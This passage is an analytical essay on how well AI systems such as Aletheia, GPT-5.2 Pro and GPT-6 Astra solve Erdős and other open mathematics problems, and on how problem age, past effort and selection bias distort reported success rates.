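In a wiki that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems, Tao writes that the difficulty of the problems varies by several orders of magnitude. At one end is a core of very interesting but extremely difficult problems, and at the other is a "long tail" of problems that few people have explored, many of them within reach of current AI tools. Tao warns that it is hard to tell where a problem belongs without an expert review of the literature, but he suggests that a problem may well belong to the tail if the literature states it only once and shows little sign of later work on it.

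The unit distance problem is clearly one of the core problems. Erdős posed it in 1946, and Quanta Magazine calls it one of his best-known problems. An OpenAI model disproved his conjecture in May 2026, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

Tao's rule is based on how often Erdős posed a problem, not on the problem's age. Repetition is informative because Erdős still could not answer a question he asked again years later, and each new statement reached new readers. But the rule can fail in both directions. Unpublished failures can make a problem look untried, and a problem can appear in several papers even though only Erdős has thought about it.

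### Gemini and 700 open problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about the tail. From 2 to 9 December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. They could not have checked 700 proofs by hand, so they filtered the answers in stages.

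1. Aletheia has a verifier that checks arguments written in ordinary language. It marked 212 of the 700 answers as potentially correct.
2. A team of mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant areas, quickly removed answers that looked wrong. They accepted some errors of judgment for the sake of speed and left 27 candidates.
3. Experts examined the 27 closely. When a solution was correct but might not be new, they consulted outside specialists.

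The team gave a definite grade to 200 of the 212 answers and marked the other 12 as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the 200 graded answers, 137 had fundamental flaws and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

The other 50 correct answers solved a misread version of the problem, which was often trivial. Some misreadings came from errors on Bloom's site or in Erdős's papers. Most arose because the team had not given Aletheia the site's definitions of ambiguous terms.

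The 13 meaningful results fall into four groups.

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | #652, #1051 |
| New solution to one part of the problem | #654, #1040 |
| Aletheia's own solution, which people later found in the literature | #397, #659, #935, #1089 |
| Published solution that Aletheia located | #333, #591, #705, #992, #1105 |

*The 13 meaningful results as Feng and colleagues classify them.*

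Nine of the 13 problems therefore already had solutions. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution to #333 was in a 1977 paper by Erdős himself. The team had once counted nine solutions as new, but that number fell to four as they and outside experts found earlier work. Feng and colleagues say that checking the literature and the intended meaning of the problems took longer than any other step. They warn that the remaining four solutions may not be new either.

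Problem #1040 shows that a problem's age can be weak evidence that it is hard. Erdős and two co-authors published it in 1958, so it was 67 years old in 2025. It concerns the transfinite diameter of a set of points in the plane, which is the largest possible geometric mean of the distances between n of its points, in the limit as n grows. Each polynomial with leading coefficient 1 whose roots all lie in the set has a region where its absolute value is below 1. The question is whether the transfinite diameter determines how small the area of that region can be.

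Aletheia answered no with two sets that both have transfinite diameter 0. The first consists of 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Every root lies between 0 and 1, so any point less than 1/2 from the midpoint is less than 1 from every root. The polynomial is therefore below 1 in absolute value on that whole disk, and the area is at least π/4, or about 0.785. The second set consists of the first and a copy of it shifted by, for example, 10. The polynomial z(z − 10) is below 1 in absolute value only in small patches around 0 and 10, which have a total area of less than 0.07.

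The other part of #1040 asks whether the area can be made arbitrarily small whenever the transfinite diameter is at least 1. Other researchers had published a partial result on this question in 2025, and Aletheia tried to use it but failed. The part that was solved needed only a simple example, and Feng and colleagues could find no earlier solution to it.

Problem #652 dates from 1997. It concerns n points in the plane, ranked by how many different distances each has to the other points, from the lowest count upward. Erdős asked whether the count for the kth point must be at least α<sub>k</sub>√n, where α<sub>k</sub> grows without limit as k grows. Aletheia drew circles centered on each of the first k points so that they passed through all the others. If the counts are below α<sub>k</sub>√n, there are fewer than kα<sub>k</sub>√n circles, yet each of the other n − k points lies on at least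 k of them. A theorem that János Pach and Micha Sharir published in 1998 limits how often points and circles can meet in this way. It forces α<sub>k</sub> to be at least a constant times k<sup>1/4</sup>, so the answer is yes. The problem stayed listed as open for 27 years after that theorem was published.

Feng and colleagues consider #1051 the most substantial of the four. Erdős and Graham published it in 1980, and a 2016 paper and other work had addressed closely related questions but not settled it. Let a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, … be increasing whole numbers such that, for some c > 1, a<sub>n</sub> > c<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> for all large n. The claim is that the sum of the terms 1/(a<sub>n</sub>a<sub>n+1</sub>) is irrational.

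The proof starts by assuming that the sum is a fraction with denominator q. Multiplying the part of the sum from the nth term onward by q and by the product a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>…a<sub>n</sub> must then give a positive whole number, because the product cancels the denominators of all the earlier terms. But if a<sub>n</sub> grows like L<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>, with L > 1, the product grows like L<sup>2·2<sup>n</sup></sup> while that part of the sum shrinks like L<sup>−3·2<sup>n</sup></sup>. The result is then close to qL<sup>−2<sup>n</sup></sup>, which soon falls below 1. Most of the proof, which fits on a couple of pages, shows that the numbers a<sub>n</sub> would have to grow this regularly.

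Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". They think the right expert could easily have solved any of the open questions that Aletheia answered, with the possible exception of #1051. They also find it plausible that people had discovered all the new solutions years ago and thought them too minor to publish.

Since the team formed this view after seeing the solutions, hindsight may have made the problems look easier than they were. The nine existing solutions are better evidence, because people had produced them without AI. Problem #397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the test's examiners considered something very similar suitable for school students. However, the conclusion applies only to the problems that Aletheia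 solved, and does not show that the other 687 are obscure or that they are hard.

### Why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate

Only four of the 13 results were new (0.6% of the 700 problems), and only two of those settled a whole problem (0.3%). The other nine show that Aletheia could find or reproduce known mathematics, so the overall figure of 13 in 700, or 1.9%, does not measure how often AI solves open problems.

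The 700 problems are not a suitable denominator either. Some already had solutions, some had faulty wording, and nobody knows how many had received a serious attempt. Suppose 200 were neglected and all four new solutions came from them. Aletheia's rate of new solutions would then be 2% on the neglected problems and zero on the other 500. The combined rate of 0.6% would describe neither group, and it would change if Bloom added another hundred neglected problems.

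The filtering could also have hidden successes. The human graders never studied the 488 answers the verifier rejected, and the quick first review may have discarded correct answers. Aletheia might have solved the intended version of some of the 50 problems it misread if it had been given the site's definitions. By early February 2026, people using other AI systems had solved six more problems (#205, #281, #401, #543, #728 and #729) for which the December run had produced no accepted solution. A count from one week with one system is therefore a poor guide even to what AI could do that winter.

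Public reports of AI solutions have a different bias, because people rarely announce that a model failed. Tao (2026) made this point in January and praised a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both failures and successes. According to the database, the true success rate on Erdős problems was about one or two percent, with successes heavily concentrated among the easier problems. At the time, Tao saw no sign that the median Erdős problem was within reach. The rate is close to the 1.9% from the Gemini study, but the two are comparable only if both studies counted rediscoveries and partial answers the same way.

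*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, recommends recording the exact statement attempted, the resources used and any human help, because a success rate alone can hide differences in these. For old problems, a tester should also include the record of earlier human attempts, because without it no one can tell whether a solution came from the core or the tail.

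### Two early AI solutions

Aristotle solved Problem #124, the one Erdős had stated without a necessary condition, in November 2025. The easier version, from 1997, was 28 years old. Bloom objected to calling it "open for 30 years" as if people had been trying all that time. Bloom had entered it on the site without ever trying to solve it. One mathematician on the site's forum remembered thinking about it briefly and missing the connection that solves it.

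The easier version starts with a set of bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. All the powers of every base go on a list, with a separate 1 for each base. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different entries on this list.

Brown's criterion, a known theorem, guarantees this if the list, in increasing order, starts with 1 and each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier ones. For any entry x, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these amounts over all the bases gives at least x − 1, as the criterion requires, so the whole proof takes one paragraph.

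Burr, Erdős and colleagues posed the harder version in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (1996). It leaves out the smallest powers, including the 1s, and requires that no number above 1 divide all the bases. Brown's criterion no longer applies directly, because the list doesn't start with 1, and Aristotle's proof does not settle this version. Bloom compared the easier version to a competition problem and suspected that it might have already appeared in one.

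In the same discussion, Joseph Myers argued that the easier unsolved problems overlap a great deal in difficulty with the harder competition problems. A tester who classes competition problems as easy and all open problems as hard would therefore label some problems of similar difficulty differently.

The proof of Problem #281 had a better claim to be a real advance. Erdős and Graham posed the problem in 1980, and Neel Somani obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro about 45 years later, in January 2026. Shortly before that, the problem's page on Bloom's site listed only two easy observations and no serious partial results.

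The problem starts with an infinite list of whole numbers n<sub>1</sub>, n<sub>2</sub>, and so on. For each number on the list, choose a remainder and cross out every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by the number. Suppose that, whatever remainders one chooses, the integers left over have density 0, meaning they make up a vanishing share of all integers. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for any ε > 0, there is some k such that using only the first k numbers leaves a share smaller than ε for every choice of remainders.

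GPT-5.2 Pro's proof used ergodic theory, which studies the long-run averages of systems that evolve by a fixed rule. The Decoder reports that Tao called the proof "rather different" from earlier ones that might have influenced it, and considered it perhaps the clearest case yet of an AI system solving an open problem. KoishiChan then found the older way to prove the result, using Rogers's theorem.

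That route starts with Rogers's theorem, which implies that the first k numbers leave the largest share when every chosen remainder is 0, so only that choice needs checking. For that choice, a 1936 theorem by Harold Davenport and Erdős shows that if the full list leaves density 0, the share left by the first k numbers shrinks to 0 as k grows. Erdős had helped prove this second theorem 44 years before he asked the question. The argument, which differs from the GPT-5.2 Pro proof, is only a few lines long for someone who knows both theorems.

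The site's totals reflect this first wave. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, according to Quanta Magazine, or between five and six a month. Feng and colleagues report that the solved total then rose from 420 at the end of October 2025 to 483 about three months later. That is about 21 a month. *Erdős problems in the AI era* gives totals of 565 in August 2026 and 576 on 17 October. By then the pace had dropped to about five a month.

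The slowdown is only weak evidence that the remaining problems are harder. One would expect a slowdown if people and AI systems were solving the easy problems first, as Bloom had hoped when he started the site. But the totals include more than new solutions, and attention to the site also changed. Quanta Magazine reports that Tao had stepped away from the Erdős community, and that Noga Alon, who had solved dozens of the problems, no longer tried because AI had made it pointless.

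### Lists that favor stubborn problems

Some collections have the opposite bias. Fan Chung's students began a website of Erdős's graph theory problems in 2010. It has 170 entries, and *About this Website* describes them as some of the most difficult problems in the field. Erdős's favorites and the 68 problems that Bloom selected for Epoch AI were also chosen for difficulty or importance.

An invented example shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose half of all new problems are easy, with a 20% chance of being solved at each serious attempt, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. A famous list includes only problems that remain unsolved after ten attempts. About 11% of the easy problems and 90% of the hard ones remain unsolved, so 89% of the problems on the list are hard, compared with half of newly posed problems that nobody has tried.

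A system that can solve every easy problem and no hard one would score 50% on the new problems but only 11% on the famous ones. Judging it by the first score would overstate its ability on problems that people have tried and failed to solve, while judging it by the second would understate how much it could help with ordinary questions that mathematicians never had time for. A list of famous problems is better for finding the limit of human ability, but the failure rate on it is weak evidence about unsolved problems in general.

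### When being overlooked is a kind of difficulty

One might reply that overlooking a problem is a human failure. For 27 years, nobody recorded that the theorem of Pach and Sharir answers #652. If people did not notice, perhaps noticing was the hard part, and a system that makes the connection has done something they could not.

This is right when people studied the problem and missed the idea. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes such a case, problem #1196, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Tao said that the people who had looked at it had collectively taken a slightly wrong turn at the first move. The problem may have been easier than expected, but neglect does not explain its age. Failures like these show that the idea was hard for people to find, even if the proof looks short afterward.

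The reply also partly applies to mathematicians as a group. They can't compare every open question with every published theorem. Feng and colleagues point out that experts' time is limited, and they see a role for AI in work held back mainly by a lack of attention. A system that examines 700 problems in a week can do something the profession has never organized itself to do, even if the right specialist would find each solution easy.

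But a missed connection is evidence of difficulty only if people seriously looked at the problem and had a chance to see the connection. A specialist in incidence geometry, the field of the Pach–Sharir theorem, could probably have answered #652 if somebody had asked. A model that solves such a problem shows wide knowledge and the ability to apply it, which is useful, but the problem was still within reach of human experts.

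If an unsolved problem has no record of attempts, a tester can arrange some. For example, three suitable specialists could each work on it for a month without AI. If one of them solves it, the problem had stayed open mostly because people neglected it. If all three fail, it may still be easy for someone else, but the three serious attempts are some evidence that it is hard.

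## Do age and past effort predict what AI solves?

If a long record of failed attempts is a sign that a problem is hard for AI, then AI systems should solve old, much-attempted problems less often than other open ones. Checking this requires a list of every problem a system tried, including the ones it failed to solve, but announcements rarely include such a list. Tao made this complaint again in his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. Epoch AI quotes him as saying, "Successes are announced and failures are not." He also objected that reports often leave out the cost, the amount of human guidance, and how much of a solution was already in the literature.

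On 1 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced new results on ten problems. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, repeated an unconfirmed rumor that the company had tried about 500, which would be a success rate of 2%. In comments under an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, its writer guessed that the rate was at most 1% to 5%. Even a confirmed total would not show whether age and past effort predicted the results, because that also depends on which problems the model failed to solve. Age would have predicted a good deal if those problems were much older than the ten successes, but age and effort would have predicted nothing if both groups were about equally old and heavily studied.

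### Sixty-eight problems under the same conditions

FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 conjectures from Bloom's site, comes closest to a controlled test. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI published the first results in September 2026. Bloom had criticized using his whole site as a benchmark because its problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and past effort. For this set, he required each problem's solution to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He says most of the 68 have received a great deal of attention in the past few decades.

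Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. The models worked without human help or internet access but could search a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved #74 for $218 and #126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 did not solve any of the conjectures.

Astra's score of two depends heavily on the spending limit. It would have been zero with a $200 limit. A $500 limit would have added a third success, Astra's disproof of #1, which cost $405 in the same run. The run went past $300 because Epoch AI had metered Astra at an older model's prices, which were about half of Astra's own. Two successes are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the 68 were a random sample of similar problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

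Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and the number of solved conjectures rose to five.

| Problem | Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | A graph can need infinitely many colors even if one can make any finite part bipartite by deleting very few links | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
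| #126 | Take any n whole numbers and add them in pairs: the number of different primes that divide the sums grows faster than log n | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed multiple of 2<sup>n</sup> | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | A graph on n points with at least (k − 1)n/2 + 1 links contains every tree on k + 1 points | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
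| #571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to but not including 2, there is a bipartite graph that a graph on n points can avoid with about n<sup>α</sup> links but no more | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

*The conjectures that GPT-6 Astra solved in Epoch AI's attempts.*

Problem #1 is the most interesting case for the question of age, because it was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. Erdős posed it in 1931. It concerns sets of n positive integers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2<sup>n−1</sup> have this property, and earlier mathematicians had found such sets whose largest number was only about 0.22 × 2<sup>n</sup>. Erdős believed that this multiple of 2<sup>n</sup> could not be made arbitrarily small. Astra showed that it can be if n is large enough.

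One old problem can't settle whether age predicts what Astra can solve. If age were irrelevant, the oldest problem would still have a 5 in 68 chance (about 7%) of being among the five solved, so its early solution is only slight evidence against age as a marker. The evidence for age is that #1 cost more per success than any of the other four, and Astra failed at it half the time.

### What the repeated attempts show

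The scored run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, or about one for every $10,000. The further attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000 and added three solutions, or about one for every $67,000. Astra never solved 63 of the conjectures. It had completed between two and five attempts at 56 of those, for a total of 172 failed attempts.

These results are far too uneven for all the problems to have had the same chance of success. On conjectures with more than one completed attempt, Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7.3%. If every attempt had that chance of success, the probability of six successes in a row on #74 would be about one in seven million. Astra could solve two of the conjectures reliably and three others some of the time, but most of the rest were probably well beyond it at these budgets.

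These counts give a standard estimate of roughly 0.7 for the correlation between two attempts at the same conjecture. By the earlier formula for correlated attempts, three attempts at one conjecture provide about as much information about the model's average success rate as 1.25 attempts at different conjectures. The 172 failures provide only about as much evidence as 70 independent failures. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI did not plan how many times to attempt each conjecture and the budgets varied.

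Astra disproved #74 in all six attempts and never needed more than $271, so a model of similar ability would probably have disproved it with $300. The failure of all four other models was therefore not just bad luck. Their failures on #548 are much weaker evidence that they are less able than Astra, which solved that problem in only one of three attempts, at a cost of more than $300.

By Epoch AI's first assessment, the six disproofs of #74 use three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of #126 also use three. The two disproofs of #1 are essentially the same. So #74 could be solved in several ways, but neither the people who had worked on it nor the four other models found any of them. Past failures, whether by older models or by people, would have been a poor guide to what the next model could do.

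These results show that an AI system can solve a problem for less than $300 even after the problem has received decades of attention. They don't show that the 56 unsolved conjectures had received more human effort than the five solved ones, because the paper gives no count of human attempts for any of the 68. Testing whether past effort predicts what AI solves would require problems that differ in past effort, and this set contains few that people had ignored.

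By late October, anyone relying on the September scores would have badly underestimated what AI could solve. Bloom estimated that, before he made his selection, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber. He names #90 (the unit distance conjecture), #146 and #183 as famous problems on which people had written many papers with partial results. According to Epoch AI, many of the 17 solutions known by 29 October came from OpenAI's October release.

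That total combines solutions from different systems with different budgets, so it is not a score. Some of the conjectures are also only parts of a problem. Three of the 68 concern the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. The answer was known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the set has a separate conjecture for each. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the October release, lists a proof that five colors are not enough. This disproves one of the three conjectures but leaves the problem open.

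### Lists chosen for other reasons

In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment on a much less selective list, all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in the Formal Conjectures library. Their agent, which searches for Lean proofs, resolved nine of them, or 2.5%. Volunteers had built up the list by formalizing whatever they chose, so some entries were separate parts of the same problem, or easier or harder variants.

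The nine statements belong to seven problems, and Epoch AI counts only four of those as unambiguously solved: #26, #125, #152 and #846. For #12 the agent settled two of three parts, and for #138 it settled only a variant. For #741 it disproved the conjecture under one reading of "density" and proved it under another, while a third reading is still open.

The agent also resolved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a success rate of 8.9%, which is more than three times its rate on the Erdős statements. Most of the sequence conjectures have probably received little attention, so the gap is what one would expect if past effort were a marker of difficulty for AI. This comparison is more useful than most because the same agent worked on both lists. However, a program had translated the sequence conjectures into Lean, and a faulty translation can make a conjecture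 easier. The two lists also differ in subject, so past effort may not have caused the gap.

OpenAI's October release reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems and covered many more areas of mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes the 372 as groups of results. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI answered part of Tao's complaint by publishing the number of problems tried. It also released estimates of the computing used and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

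The 372 results amount to 9.3% of the problems tried, and the full solutions, about 234, amount to 5.9%. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, that OpenAI withdrew three papers, and that 14 others needed repairs. They put the success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement at 45%. The fall from 45% to 9% in a short time shows how much the rate depends on the choice of problems, not that the model got worse.

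| Test | Problems or statements tried | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, scored run of GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts by GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 5 | 7.4% |
| Google DeepMind agent, Erdős statements | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Google DeepMind agent, sequence conjectures | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI's October release, any result | About 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |
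| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | About 4,000 | About 234 | 5.9% |

*Success rates with a known denominator.*

This table is weak evidence about whether Bloom's selection is harder for AI than the wider set of Erdős statements, because different systems tried the two lists. Astra's 2.9% on Bloom's selection is close to the Google DeepMind agent's 2.5% on the wider set, but Astra is a newer model, and its greater ability could have canceled out the greater difficulty of its problems. Comparing the agent with GPT-5.5, which scored zero on Bloom's selection, doesn't help much either, because a system with a true rate of 2.5% would score zero on 68 problems about 17% of the time.

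The rates also measure different things. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind required a complete proof in Lean, so a model could find a correct argument and still fail because it could not formalize it in time. OpenAI accepted proofs in ordinary language and included special cases. Google DeepMind counted separate parts of a problem as separate successes. OpenAI's figure of three hours of computing is an average over its published results, so it doesn't show how much computing OpenAI used on the other 3,600 or so problems.

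### Fame and importance

Many of the most heavily studied problems were resolved in 2026. djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The average over those 34 years was less than one a year, which is close to what the constant rate of 0.01 would give for 100 problems. At that rate, one would expect half a solution in six months.

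Mentions are a better sign of attention than age is, though people can mention a problem without working on it. About a third of the 100 most-mentioned problems were solved within months. If attention marked problems that AI cannot solve, these 100 should have been among the last to be solved.

This refutes the claim that famous problems are out of AI's reach, but fame may still be related to difficulty. Testing for a relationship would require the share of problems solved at each level of the ranking, for example among those ranked 101 to 300 and 301 to 1,000, and the number of attempts at each level. Attempts matter because famous problems attract more AI effort, just as they attract more human effort. Suppose an AI attempt has a 2% chance of solving a famous problem and a 10% chance of solving an obscure one. If each famous problem gets 20 independent attempts and each obscure one gets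 a single attempt, AI will solve about 33% of the famous problems and 10% of the obscure ones, so the famous problems will look easier even though they are harder.

A ranking by mentions should also include only mentions made before the solutions appear. A newly solved problem attracts a burst of papers, which could lift it into the top 100 and make the most-discussed problems look easier than they were.

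OpenAI's release allows a rough comparison by importance, with a more even number of attempts per problem. According to Leech and colleagues, its proofs cover 90 of ProofAtlas's 500 most important open problems, as ranked by language models. That is a rate of 18% if OpenAI tried all 500, and higher if it tried fewer. At least 3,500 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried must have been outside the top 500. Even if all 372 groups included a result on one of those, the rate outside the top 500 would be at most 10.6%. The model therefore seems to have done better on the important problems than on the rest.

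The important problems may have been easier, but other explanations are possible. OpenAI may have spent more on them. It said that one result, the first proof that a whole strip of the complex plane contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure. It may also have used a different standard for what to publish, since progress on a special case of a famous problem is worth a paper, while the same progress on a minor problem may not be. And a problem with a large literature gives a model more partial results and methods to build on.

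That last possibility alone would make age and past effort weaker evidence of difficulty, because a model that can read the whole literature may benefit more from partial results than any one person could. The problems with the longest record of attempts are not necessarily the hardest for such a model.

Counterexamples settled only a minority of the old problems solved in 2026, so the evidence does not support the general explanation that the conjectures were false and nobody had looked hard enough to disprove them. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was similar, at 78 of 372, or 21%.

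### Estimates recorded before the solutions

Unlike these lists, FrontierMath: Open Problems includes estimates of past effort that contributors made before anyone had solved the problems. Epoch AI presents the collection as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics. In principle, one could check whether the problems AI solved first had fewer recorded attempts and shorter estimated times.

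By August 2026, AI systems had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones, according to Understanding AI. Two problems from the pilot, the hypergraph problem and the M₂₃ polynomial, now have both a solution and a full set of survey answers. Both had 5–10 recorded attempts, and M₂₃ had the longer estimated time.

Neither problem was near the top of the pilot's range for attempts or for time, and the one with the shorter estimate was solved first. This would be expected if the estimates were informative, but two problems picked at random would fall in the expected order half the time. A serious test would list every estimate in the pilot, including those for problems that Epoch AI later removed, and compare the solved problems with the unsolved ones after the same AI attempts on all of them.

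Changes to the list make such a test harder. In March 2026, Epoch AI removed a problem after an AI system generated a solution, because it decided that no solution would be publishable in its own right. Like the later removal of the hypergraph problem, this lowers AI's apparent success rate. Epoch AI later dropped an algebra problem about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough to check exists. Dropping a task that may be impossible raises the rate. In July it removed two problems because the programs for checking solutions were not reliable enough.

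The definition of an AI solution has also changed. When a team solved the M₂₃ problem with the help of AI, Epoch AI first recorded it as solved by humans, because a team member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a label for joint solutions in which AI was instrumental, and suggested counting these as AI solutions when a yes-or-no answer is needed. A solution can therefore be reclassified from human to AI without any new mathematics. Three people and Claude produced another of the collection's solutions, a Hadamard matrix of order 668 (a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places). Epoch AI provisionally marked it as solved by AI.

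On 27 June 2026, Epoch AI also stopped displaying failed AI attempts on the site. Readers can still use the number of listed problems as a denominator, but they can no longer see there how often models tried each one, so an unsolved problem that ten models failed at looks the same as one that nobody gave to a model.

Even a complete record would cover a special kind of mathematics, because most of the problems ask for an object that a computer can check. The Epoch AI editorial board warns in its commentary that such constructions may be particularly suited to AI. If so, people's estimates of effort could predict AI success worse or better here than on problems that call for a general proof.

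### How old are the problems that AI users solve?

The widest evidence on age comes from papers that mathematicians wrote with AI's help. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to a large preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026. They used a language model to find statements about AI use, and identified 1,712 papers whose authors reported a substantive mathematical contribution from AI. Those papers contained 717 records of named open problems.

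By the authors' own descriptions, 510 of the 717 problems were fully resolved, 93 were partly resolved, 103 were still open, and 11 were unclear. Only 329 records gave the year the problem was posed. Of these, 92 dated from before 2000, including 68 from before 1990, and 36 dated from 2026.

About 28% of the dated problems were more than 25 years old. The survey does not measure what share of all open problems are that old, so it can't show whether 28% is high. The constant-rate model that Hisano and Sornette fitted to famous conjectures implies that about 46% of the open ones would date from before 2000, which would make the problems in the survey rather young. But famous conjectures may be a poor comparison, since mathematicians pose minor questions all the time and most never make a list of famous conjectures.

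Reported success hardly varies with age in the survey by Jin and colleagues. The survey lists the 50 oldest dated problems that the papers describe as fully resolved, and the most recent of these is from 1989. So at least 50 of the 68 problems from before 1990 were resolved, or 74%, compared with 71% of all 717 records.

The survey can't show that old problems are as easy for AI as new ones, because its sample consists of papers that people chose to post. If a mathematician tries ten old problems with AI, fails at nine and writes up the tenth, the survey records one success and no failures. The share of problems resolved could therefore be the same at every age even if the chance of success per attempt fell steeply with age. The survey also misses anyone who used AI without saying so.

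The recorded ages in the list of 50 can also be misleading. Its oldest entry, the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, is dated 1913, but Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948. Another entry, Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, has been a standard result since the 1950s. The AI tools named for both entries include Aristotle, which writes Lean proofs, so the papers probably formalized known theorems. Borsuk's problem is dated 1933, but mathematicians disproved his general conjecture in 1993, so any new counterexample answers a narrower and more recent question.

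Some entries overlap. The list includes two disproofs of the sum-product conjecture, which says that a finite set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. At least one of the disproofs concerns the real numbers. The version for whole numbers was still open in August, when Bloom included it in FrontierMath Erdős. Three entries on Erdős problems come from a single paper, and so do two on conjectures in algebraic geometry. Before using these ages to judge the marker, someone would need to check each entry as carefully as an open problem's status, to establish who had already solved what and which version the AI system settled.

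## Why capable people failed

The argument's fourth premise, that capable people failed because the problem is hard, is almost impossible to check while the problem is open. Once someone solves it, we can see how long the solution is, how old its ingredients are and where it departs from earlier work.

### Five explanations and what they predict

Capable people may have failed to solve a problem for several reasons, each of which would lead us to expect a different kind of solution. The idea they needed may not have existed yet, or it may have existed in a field they didn't know. Most of them may have been trying to prove a false statement. They may all have taken the same wrong first step. Or familiar methods may have been enough, but required more work than anyone was willing to do.

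| Explanation | What the solution should look like |
|---|---|
| The idea did not exist | It depends on a theory or tool newer than most of the failed attempts |
| The idea existed in another field | Its main ingredients are old, but earlier papers on the problem don't use them |
| The statement was false | It is a counterexample of a kind that few people had looked for |
| Everyone made the same first move | It is short, departs from earlier work at the start, and soon has simpler versions |
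| The labor was too great | It is very long or needs a huge computation, even after experts simplify it |

*Predictions from five explanations of a long failure.*

More than one explanation can apply to the same problem. The most objective check is when each tool used in the solution was published, because the lack of a tool can't explain failures that came after the tool was published.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a clear case of a missing idea. Pierre de Fermat stated it around 1637, but the route to its proof opened only in 1986, when Ken Ribet showed that it would follow from a 1950s conjecture about elliptic curves. Andrew Wiles then had to prove enough of that conjecture to establish the theorem. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) credits him with developing numerous new tools to do this. For more than three centuries,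 people who failed to prove the theorem lacked ideas that persistence with the old methods was unlikely to supply.

### Two problems that people solved

The sensitivity conjecture stayed open for 27 years, although its proof needs little beyond undergraduate linear algebra. It concerns functions that take n bits and return one bit. A function's sensitivity is the largest number of bits in any one input that would each change the output if flipped alone. Block sensitivity is the same count for non-overlapping groups of bits, with each group flipped together. In 1992, Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy conjectured that block sensitivity is at most some fixed power of sensitivity. Before 2019, the best general bound was exponential in sensitivity.

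Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial had turned the question into one about the n-dimensional cube, which has 2<sup>n</sup> corners, each joined to n others. It was enough to show that in any set of more than half the corners, some corner has many neighbors in the same set. Hao Huang proved in 2019 that some corner always has at least √n such neighbors.

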